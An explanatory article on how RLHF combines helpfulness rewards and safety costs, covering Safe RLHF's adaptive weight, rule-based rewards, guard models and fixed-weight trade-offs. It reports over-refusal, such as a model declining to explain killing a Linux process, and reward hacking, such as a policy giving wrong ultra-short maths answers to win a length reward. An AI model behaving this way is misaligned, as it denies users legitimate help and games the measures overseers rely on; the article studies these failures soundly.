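# Combining Helpfulness and Safety Rewards When Training Dialogue Models: Fixed and Adaptive Weights

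## What is being added together, and why the two goals conflict

A dialogue model is a language model that converses with people, such as ChatGPT or Claude. After its initial training on large amounts of text, it does little more than continue the text it is given, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes responses, a second model trained on human judgments scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

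Developers want those responses to be helpful and also safe. Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the two wishes have to become one. The usual way is to score each response twice and combine the scores as

R − νC

Here R is a helpfulness reward, higher for responses that serve the user better. C is a cost, positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The weight ν (nu) sets how many points of reward one point of cost cancels. Some developers fix ν before training. Others, including Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) in *Safe RLHF*, use a rule to adjust it during training.

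### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a prompt from a dataset, such as a user's question. The policy, which is the language model being trained, generates a response by sampling from a probability distribution over possible responses, so the same prompt can yield a refusal one time and a full answer the next. A reward model then takes the prompt and response and returns a score. In the standard set-up described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the score covers the whole response and the episode ends there. The next prompt comes from the dataset, regardless of the previous response.

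A raw score means little by itself. A 3 is good news if the policy usually gets 1 on that prompt, and bad news if it usually gets 5. The algorithm therefore subtracts an estimate of the expected score, and the remainder is the advantage, A. The policy update follows from it:

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

The term π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes this response more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and they move further when A is larger in magnitude. Subtracting the expected score makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, as long as the amount subtracted depends only on the prompt.

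Whatever the developers care about can affect the parameters only through A, so helpfulness and safety must be added together at some point before the update.

The last part of the loop is the KL penalty. A reward model only approximates what people want, and if training pushes its score hard enough, the policy ends up with responses that score well and read badly. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that are no more useful than before, and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. To hold this back, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model π_ref, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

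maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The algorithm estimates it by averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the sampled responses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves it less free to raise the reward.

Use of the drift penalty varies widely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include one, but many developers who train models for reasoning have switched it off. Where the penalty is used, the objective is already a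 weighted sum of reward and drift, with β as the weight, before safety is added.

### PPO and GRPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, one of two algorithms that recur in this literature. PPO takes several update steps on the same batch of samples, which reduces the number of samples needed but risks changing the policy far too much. To limit this, it tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced it. For a language model, an action is usually one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Once the ratio passes a set limit, typically 1.2 for actions with a positive advantage and 0.8 for those with a negative one, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets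 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit averaged −0.39.

PPO estimates advantages with a second network, called the value function or critic, which predicts the score to expect from each point in the response. For a language model, the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for training on mathematics. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and compares them with one another:

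A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the best response more likely and the other three less likely. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the objective, whereas PPO in RLHF subtracts it from the reward. The method soon spread beyond mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it to bring a general-purpose model closer to human preferences. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the quality of the estimate varies with the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards, and a group whose members all score the same provides no training signal.

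The 2017 PPO paper also contains a small precedent for adaptive weights. As an alternative to clipping, Schulman and colleagues tried a KL penalty with an adaptive weight β, where the KL term measured the distance from the policy just before each update, not from the original model. They doubled β when the policy had moved more than 1.5 times a target distance and halved it when the policy had moved less than the target divided by 1.5. On the robotics tasks, the best adaptive setting scored an average of 0.74 and the best fixed β scored 0.72, while clipping beat both. With only three random seeds per task, a gap of 0.02 is too small to show which is better, and the results may not carry over to dialogue models. Still, the near-tie is a reason not to assume that an adaptive weight will outperform a fixed one.

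### Two requests that pull in different directions

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, illustrate the conflict with the question of how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B follows the instruction and is more complete and better organized. An annotator should prefer B when judging only helpfulness and A when judging only harm. B has both the higher helpfulness score, R, and the higher harm score, C.

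Neither judgment is mistaken, so better annotators would not remove the disagreement. Somebody has to decide how much helpfulness a given amount of harm outweighs, and in the combined reward that decision is ν. The refusal wins exactly when

ν > (R_B − R_A) / (C_B − C_A)

If B leads by 4 points on helpfulness and by 8 on cost, any ν above 0.5 favours the refusal.

The second request is harmless. Lambert reproduces an exchange from around the 2023 release of Llama 2, Meta's family of open models. A user asks how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program with a command named "kill". The model declined to give instructions for harming "Linux processes or any other living being". Refusing a request that the model could have answered safely is called over-refusal.

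Both responses are harmless and only one is useful, so with accurate scores any reasonable ν would favour the useful one. But the same parameters have to handle both requests. Training that makes refusals more likely after one sentence containing "kill" can make them more likely after another, unless the training data also include harmless prompts that look alarming. A policy can therefore become too cautious even though nobody chose to make it less helpful on Linux questions.

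Lambert warns against blaming RLHF alone for such cases. The instructions a company places before every conversation and its guidelines for collecting data also play a part. He also reports that over-refusal has become less prominent as developers have narrowed the range of harms they train against and built benchmarks for it.

### The prompt mix as a hidden weight

Bai and colleagues had run into over-caution a year before the Linux example. They collected data for the two goals separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more* harmful response. The conflict already appeared in the preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models that learn from such comparisons. A model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse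 than chance on the other. Training on a mixture worked better, and a preference model trained this way supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

Earlier in the project, many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They might recommend therapy and professional help to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded from scores on held-out prompts that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. On red-teaming prompts, the policy scored in the upper tail of the human comparison data, while on helpfulness prompts it scored in the ordinary range and still had room to improve.

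Bai and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the imbalance. A policy can do well on a red-teaming prompt just by recognising that the request is harmful and replying with something like "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes much more skill. Their data collection method made the imbalance worse, because workers who always pick the more harmful response show a model what to avoid but never what a skilful answer looks like. They wanted the policy to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but their data contained few examples of this. For future work, they proposed having workers choose the best response instead.

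In the meantime they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem. A little algebra shows why this should help. If a share p of the prompts comes from the helpfulness set and the rest from red-teaming, the average reward that training maximises is

p · (average reward on helpfulness prompts) + (1 − p) · (average reward on red-teaming prompts)

That is a weighted sum, with p and 1 − p as the weights. Moving p from one half to three quarters changes the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the safety weight from 1:1 to 3:1, even though the formula for scoring a response stays the same and the code contains no ν. The proportions of the two datasets used to train the preference model act as another hidden weight, although Bai and colleagues found larger preference models much less sensitive to them.

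The prompt share controls the balance less precisely than ν. It determines how often training visits each kind of request, but not how to trade help against harm within a single response, which is necessary for the serial-killer question. The prompt share still matters once ν is introduced. Dai and colleagues adjusted their mix of prompts before each of three rounds of training, while a separate rule adapted the safety weight during each round. Two experiments with the same ν and different prompts therefore train with different balances, and a comparison between fixed and adaptive weights means little unless both runs draw on the same prompts.

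### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

Averaging over many prompts gives each policy a pair of scores, a helpfulness reward and a cost. A pair is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better on one score without being worse on the other. The set of these pairs is the Pareto front. The weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, combines the two scores into one number by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results.

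The table uses four invented policies to show how these ideas relate. Its last three columns give R − νC for a small, a medium and a large weight ν.

| Policy | Average R | Average C | ν = 0.1 | ν = 1 | ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses anything sensitive | 1 | −4 | 1.4 | 5 | **21** |
| Refuses harmful requests, answers the rest | 4 | −3 | 4.3 | **7** | 19 |
| Answers everything | 6 | 1 | **5.9** | 5 | 1 |
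| Refuses some harmless requests, answers some harmful ones | 3 | −1 | 3.1 | 4 | 8 |

The first three policies are Pareto optimal. Switching from one to another improves one score and worsens the other, so choosing among them is a value judgment. The fourth is less helpful and more harmful than the second, so nobody should want it, whatever their values.

The value of ν determines which point on the front has the highest weighted sum. Below 0.5 it is the policy that answers everything, between 0.5 and 3 it is the second policy, and above 3 it is the policy that refuses anything sensitive. The fourth policy never has the highest sum when both weights are positive, because another policy is better on one score and no worse on the other.

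A policy that over-refuses may sit at the cautious end of the front, where making it more helpful would make it less safe, and the remedy is a smaller ν. Or it may sit off the front, like the fourth policy, in which case better training could make it more helpful without making it less safe. Considered alone, the refusal to kill a Linux process is an example of the second case. Whether a developer can fix it without making the policy less safe on dangerous prompts depends on how well the policy distinguishes harmless prompts from dangerous ones, and choosing a weight does not by itself give it that ability.

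### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Papers on this subject often call the fixed weighted sum "reward shaping". Dai and colleagues use the term for the baseline they compare with their adaptive method, citing Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). That paper is about something else, and its guarantee of policy invariance does not apply to the fixed weighted sum.

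In the older sense, shaping means giving a learner extra rewards along the way so that it finds a good policy sooner. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* traces the idea to animal training. The extra rewards are meant to leave the goal unchanged, but carelessly chosen ones can change it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, gives a toy example with a bicycle. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses only 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and can collect points forever without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real experiment from 1998 in which the designers rewarded progress towards the goal but forgot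 to punish riding away from it, and the simulated bicycle went round in circles.

Ng and colleagues worked out which additions are safe. Assign to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the problem discounts later rewards. With no discounting (γ = 1), the additions along any path cancel except for the first and last potentials, so riding in a circle earns nothing extra. In the bicycle example, each move back now costs an additional 3 points, which exactly undoes the bonus for the move forward. Ng and colleagues proved that additions of this form leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved a converse: any other addition may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the problem.

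The theorem allows very little change to a dialogue model's reward. An episode begins with a prompt and ends with a finished response, after which the potential is zero. Without discounting, the additions over the whole response sum to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt, so they cannot raise the total reward of a refusal relative to that of an answer.

The term −νC differs from one response to the next, so it can change a preference for the detailed answer about serial killers into a preference for the refusal. Developers add it for that purpose. Dai and colleagues compare their method with "reward shaping", by which they mean R − νC with a constant ν. The best policy may change with the value of ν.

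The phrase has since gained another use. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply it to rescaling or capping a single reward so that extreme scores do not destabilise training. This use involves no second objective, so there is no weight between objectives.

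## Where the helpfulness and safety scores come from

The combined reward R − νC is computed from two existing scores, R and C. Before choosing ν, developers have to decide what to ask annotators, or which rules to write, and build a model that turns the answers into numbers. Those decisions determine what a point of R or C means.

### Helpfulness scores from comparisons

A helpfulness reward model usually learns from annotators' choices between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to scores:

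P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the winning response, y_l the losing one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts any number into a probability. A lead of 0 points corresponds to a 50% chance of winning, 1 point to 73% and 3 points to 95%. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

L_R = −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

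This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so scores of 1 and 4 fit the data as well as 101 and 104. The zero point of R is therefore arbitrary, and a score of +2 or −2 doesn't by itself show whether a response is helpful.

In two of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared scores. The penalty pulls the scores towards zero and stops them from drifting, but it doesn't make zero a boundary between helpful and unhelpful responses.

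For a weighted sum the missing zero does no harm, because any constant cancels out of the advantage. (The spread of the scores does affect training, and a later section deals with it.)

### A cost with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues wanted more from the cost, because their method adjusts the safety weight according to whether average cost exceeds a limit. They asked annotators which of two responses was more harmful, and also whether each response was harmful at all. The loss for the cost model uses both answers:

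L_C = −log σ(C(y_m) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_m · C(y_m)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

In this formula, y_m is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss again. The other two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. In these terms, a response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if it is labeled harmful and 2.13 if it is labeled harmless.

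The label terms fit the same statistical model. Dai and colleagues imagine a response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. Labelling a response harmful then means ranking it as more harmful than this imaginary one, whose content doesn't need to be specified. Adding 100 to every cost would now ruin the fit, because every harmless response would be scored as harmful, with a cost above 0.

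A limit on harm is useless unless the cost scale has a fixed zero point. If a policy's two responses have costs of −3 and 1, their average is −1, which satisfies a limit of 0. If 5 is added to both, the average becomes 4, which violates the limit, although the responses and their ranking haven't changed. A cost model trained only on comparisons could produce either set of numbers. With a fixed ν, the choice between them would not affect which policy is optimal.

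### Asking annotators two questions instead of one

Annotators first check each prompt-response pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The categories also include controversial political topics and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, so the zero of C reflects a fairly broad idea of harm and would move if the list were shorter.

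Dai and colleagues tested whether asking about helpfulness and safety separately helps by having annotators give a single overall preference between responses from the first training round. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The approval rate in researchers' spot checks also fell, from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80%. These results would be consistent with annotators weighing helpfulness against harm differently when they have to give one answer.

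None of these agreement rates is high, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The advantage of separate questions may not carry over to other annotation projects. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the same two-stage procedure on a larger dataset and found agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the level that Dai and colleagues got from a single question. Agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label was much higher, at 81.68%, so people seem to find it easier to judge whether a response is harmful than which of two responses is more harmful.

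### How accurate the reward and cost models are

Dai and colleagues tested their models on comparisons and labels held back from training. The last column covers models trained on balanced data from all three rounds.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the more helpful response | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model picks the more harmful response | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
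| Cost model gets the safety label right | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The ranking figures look mediocre partly because noisy labels limit how high they can go. Suppose each annotator independently gives the right answer with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 69% agreement on helpfulness implies a p of about 0.81. Even a perfect reward model would match a single annotator only about 81% of the time. The same calculation gives 79% for safety. It is crude, since some pairs are harder than others, but it suggests better labels would help at least as much as a better model.

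The drop in label accuracy after round 1 is more worrying for a method that uses a cost of zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The drop coincides with the introduction of red-teaming prompts aimed at the current policy. From then on, the cost model misclassified about one response in seven.

Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier, using the classifier's raw output as the cost. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses and judged this policy much less harmless than the one trained with the full cost model. This may be because a classifier is normally trained on labels alone, so its loss requires it to put each response on the right side of zero but not to rank two harmful responses correctly. A policy whose answers are mostly harmful then gets little guidance on how to make them less so. Training on comparisons without labels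 preserves the ranking but provides no zero point, which the method needs to adjust the safety weight, so the weight stays fixed.

### Scores from written rules

Comparisons record which responses annotators preferred, but not why. In one OpenAI experiment, annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help someone in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) reported this case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* and tried scoring responses against an explicit policy instead.

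They broke the policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" and "complies with at least part of the request". A grader, which is a language model with instructions and a few examples, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several. N is between 18 and 23, depending on whether the right reaction to the prompt is to comply, to refuse briefly or to refuse with empathy.

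This is a weighted sum with some twenty safety weights in place of one ν, and Mu and colleagues did not set them by hand. They had a language model write four responses of known quality to each prompt. For a request that deserves a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimise

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

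averaged over pairs. The penalty is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. Because R_helpful is part of the total, the fitted weights compensate for that particular reward model's scale and habits. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. The main human labelling was of 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

In a blind human evaluation, the resulting policy avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and over-refusal in 97.0%. The corresponding figures were 100% and 84.7% for a policy trained on human safety comparisons, and 93.6% and 98.1% for one trained for helpfulness alone.

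The first version of the human-data baseline refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation because its comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues repaired the data and trained again. The experiment's results may therefore reflect the difficulty of collecting balanced comparisons as much as the merits of rules. A practical advantage of rules is that a developer who notices such a gap can write down the missing case.

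The grader has to be accurate. On the hand-labelled responses, accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 93.6% for the largest. Policies trained with weaker graders were about as safe as those trained with stronger ones but refused more harmless requests.

### Guard models and language-model graders in 2025 and 2026

Many recent projects take the safety score from a guard model, a classifier built to screen prompts and responses for harmful content. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on a safety reward alone. The model received a reward of 1 when the guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. With the model's reasoning mode off, training raised its safety rate from 47.5% to 99.7% and its refusal rate from 12.9% to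 96.6%.

The team then added a helpfulness model. Ordinary responses received its score, refusals received at most −5, and unsafe responses received at most −10. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and the safety rate was 86.5%. These caps make the zero point of the helpfulness score matter, because adding 20 to every helpfulness score would widen the gap between a good answer and a capped one by up to 20 points.

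The 86.5% came from a large language model used as a judge. A different guard model, WildGuard, scored the same trained model at 98.1%. Such scores differ partly because safety datasets follow different policies. The Qwen team's guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ. Counting these cases as unsafe raised its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 75.3 to 90.9 on the Aegis prompt benchmark, but lowered it from 80.2 to 67.9 on one from OpenAI. Where to draw the boundary that gives C its zero is partly a policy choice, so more accurate classifiers will not settle it.

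Some designs avoid adding the two scores for any single response. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, scored responses to harmful prompts with a moderation service and responses to harmless prompts with a general reward model. If no harm category scored above 0.1, the safety reward was 1; otherwise it was 1 minus the highest category score. They used the function σ to map the helpfulness score to the same range, 0 to 1. Using the two scorers gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using the general reward model for all prompts. In this design, the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, which is the hidden weight described in the previous section.

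A point system can also contain weights. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 1.5 points for a safe response to a harmful prompt. On harmless prompts that look sensitive, they gave 0.5 points for a safe response and another 1 for compliance, so a safe refusal gets 0.5 points and a safe answer gets 1.5. Taken literally, the scheme also gives 1 point to a compliant answer that the guard classifies as unsafe, so compliance counts for more than the guard's classification on these prompts.

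The most detailed recent scheme is in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), which trained reasoning models with four scores from GPT-4o, each with a weight of 1. The scores cover whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the response is free of malicious content, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the answer is useful. Helpfulness and safety still overlap in these scores, because the grading instructions for malicious content give a response half a point for avoiding harm and the other half only if it is also useful within safe limits.

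For each prompt, another language model wrote guidelines for GPT-4o on what to look for. These cut GPT-4o's average error against human scores from 0.158 to 0.101. Its judgements matched human ones in 90–94% of cases, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, between 0.78 and 0.87. Sun and colleagues do not rule out systematic bias, which is more worrying than random error because the policy can exploit it and it does not tend to average out over many responses.

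They also repeated the training with a much weaker grader, Qwen2.5-7B, whose average error was 0.201 even with guidelines. The policy averaged 97.5% on two safety benchmarks, only slightly below the 98.7% it reached with GPT-4o as the grader. However, this comparison did not measure over-refusal. Mu and colleagues also found that safety stayed stable with weak graders, but in their experiments weak graders caused more over-refusal. The stable safety scores therefore may not mean that a weak grader is good enough.

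### Weighting safety rules by their entropy

A developer with ten safety rules has to combine them before there is a single safety score to set against helpfulness. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, proposed a way to choose those weights from the ratings themselves. They had Llama 3 70B rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on each of ten rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of toxic language. For each rule they computed the entropy of its ratings,

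H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses with rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's dataset, −0.96 on one from Peking University and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to e^(−H_k/τ), with τ = 2. The weights come from the data but stay fixed afterwards, and they divide influence among safety rules only, so ν still has to come from somewhere else.

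The theoretical argument concerns what would happen if one learned the weights by gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss. The gradient for the weight of rule k is a sum over pairs:

∂L/∂w_k = Σ D_i · (rating of response A − rating of response B)

The factor D_i lies between −1 and 1 and reflects how badly the current total predicts the annotators' choice on pair i. If a rule's ratings are unrelated to what people prefer, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel, so the gradient stays near zero and a weight that starts near zero remains there.

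This argument is sound against uninformative rules, but a high-entropy rule can still be informative. The proof, in the extended version *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), assumes that a high-entropy rule is no better than random guessing at identifying the preferred response. However, a rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and always rate the better response slightly higher, giving it maximum entropy and perfect accuracy. Conversely, a rule that gives every response a 1 has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, though it cannot distinguish any two responses. Li and colleagues think a capable rater would rarely produce constant scores, and a constant would cancel out of any comparison anyway.

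The case for ENCORE depends on the correlation, which remained strong with a smaller rater (−0.94) and with twenty rules (−0.89), although both checks reused Anthropic's data.

The weights may also differ less than expected. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), the source of the rules, reports that Llama 3 70B mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1 when asked for a score from 0 to 1. With three possible ratings, entropy cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.1, so with τ = 2 the largest weight is at most 1.7 times the smallest.

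On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the right response higher, ENCORE scored 88.5%. Equal weights scored 85.5%, random weights 84.2%, and a small network that set weights for each prompt 86.0%. Language models acting as judges without further training scored between 64.0% and 81.6%. A single Bradley–Terry model trained from the default starting weights scored 66.6%, mainly because it scored the answer above the refusal on only 13.6% of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous. Training a policy on that safety score would teach it to over-refuse, whatever the value of ν.

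Li and colleagues did not train a policy with ENCORE, and it beat equal weights by only 3 points in the main experiment. With a different base model, its lead grew to 5.4 points (83.1% against 77.7%), but random weights also beat equal weights with that model, by 2.9 points, almost as much as ENCORE's lead in the main experiment.

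## Training with fixed weights

The simplest way to combine the scores is to choose ν before training and leave it alone. With more than two scores, each gets its own weight, and the objective becomes

maximise E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The weighted sum in the brackets can be written as w·r. With two scores, R and −C, and weights 1 and ν, it becomes R − νC. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls reinforcement learning on this objective multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF. The paper's weights add up to 1, so each is a share of the total.

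### Sparrow and other equal-weight sums

An early example is Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue model, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The team wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They trained one reward model to predict which responses people prefer and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. The reward for a response was its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, with terms for validity and conciseness. Because the two models' outputs cover different ranges, the team subtracted a running mean from each output and divided the result by a running standard deviation before adding them.

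Training on the preference score alone produced responses that people preferred much more often, but it also made the model break more rules when people tried to provoke it. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts. Doing both reduced them most, and people still clearly preferred the resulting model to the original. The final Sparrow model broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

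A drawback of averaging the rule scores is that breaking one of the 23 rules outright lowers the average by only 1/23, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every rule also has equal weight, so a threat lowers the average as much as a stock tip does.

*RAPO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models with GRPO, still uses equal weights. It adds a score of −1, 0 or 1 for reasoning about the risks of a request to a score of −1 or 1 for the response itself. Careful reasoning followed by a bad response and careless reasoning followed by a good response both total 0, so the combined reward does not favor either.

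### The best policy for a given set of weights

The effect of the weights is easier to see from the policy that maximises the objective, which has an exact formula. For a single prompt x, write s(y) for the weighted sum w·r(x, y). The objective is then an average over responses:

Σ π(y | x) · [s(y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Now define a policy π* by multiplying the starting probability of each response by exp(s(y)/β):

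π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the objective and the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

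For any two responses a and b, training to the optimum therefore multiplies the starting odds of a against b by exp((s(a) − s(b))/β). The weights determine which response has the higher sum, and β determines how much training raises that response's odds.

The formula depends only on the ratio of w to β, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) gives the general version, in which multiplying the combined reward by γ is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ.

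In the objective R − νC, the weight on R stays at 1 while ν grows, so changing ν alone changes both the balance between helpfulness and safety and the effective strength of the KL penalty. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + ν turns the weights into shares, 1/(1 + ν) for helpfulness and ν/(1 + ν) for safety, and turns the KL coefficient β into β/(1 + ν). Raising ν from 1 to 9 therefore increases the safety share from 50% to 90% and cuts the effective KL coefficient from β/2 to β/10.

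The formula doesn't include the proportions of the different kinds of prompt, because an ideal policy could adapt to each prompt separately. The prompt mix acts as a hidden weight only because a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt and doesn't reach the optimum.

The size of the shortfall depends on the set-up. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1, and at that value a one-point lead in reward would multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Their loss also had a term, not included in the formula, that kept training the policy on its original instruction data. The coefficient on this term fell from 8 in the first round to 1 in the third.

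### One weight, two prompts

A fixed ν can be hard to choose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one user asks how burglars open locks. The policy could give a full guide to breaking in (R = 4, C = 3), a general explanation with advice on better locks (R = 2, C = −1) or a refusal (R = −1, C = −3). Another user asks for a convincing phishing email. The policy could write it (R = 8, C = 2) or explain how to recognise one (R = 0, C = −2). The table gives R − νC for each response, with the highest value for each prompt in bold.

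| ν | Locks: full guide | Locks: general explanation | Locks: refusal | Phishing: write it | Phishing: explain the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **3.25** | 2.25 | −0.25 | **7.5** | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | **3** | 2 | **6** | 2 |
| 1.75 | −1.25 | 3.75 | **4.25** | **4.5** | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | −3.5 | 4.5 | **6.5** | 3 | **5** |

As with the serial-killer question, the safer of two responses scores higher once ν exceeds the difference in R divided by the difference in C. The general explanation therefore scores higher than the full guide when ν is above 2/4 = 0.5, and lower than the refusal when ν is above 3/2 = 1.5. On the phishing prompt, the safe response scores higher only when ν is above 8/4 = 2, so no single ν gives the top score to the general explanation on one prompt and the safe response on the other.

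An intermediate weight makes things worse, because the best policy is then often over-cautious with one user and harmful with the other. At ν = 1.75, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, it refuses the question about locks 62% of the time and writes the phishing email 73% of the time.

At ν = 1, gaining 8 points of helpfulness for 4 points of cost is a good trade, and a developer who still rejects it probably wants a limit on harm, which an exchange rate can't express. Another possible explanation is that the scores don't measure how much good or harm a response does. A lead of 8 points means that annotators would almost always pick that response as more helpful, not that it does eight times as much good as one with a 1-point lead.

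Adjusting ν during training doesn't solve this if the same ν applies to every prompt at any moment. The two prompts would need different weights, or the developer would need better scores.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Multi-Reward Hacking* when they trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. In one example, a model had to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked out the correct answer, 4, in 205 tokens, but after training on the plain sum of the two rewards, it gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens.

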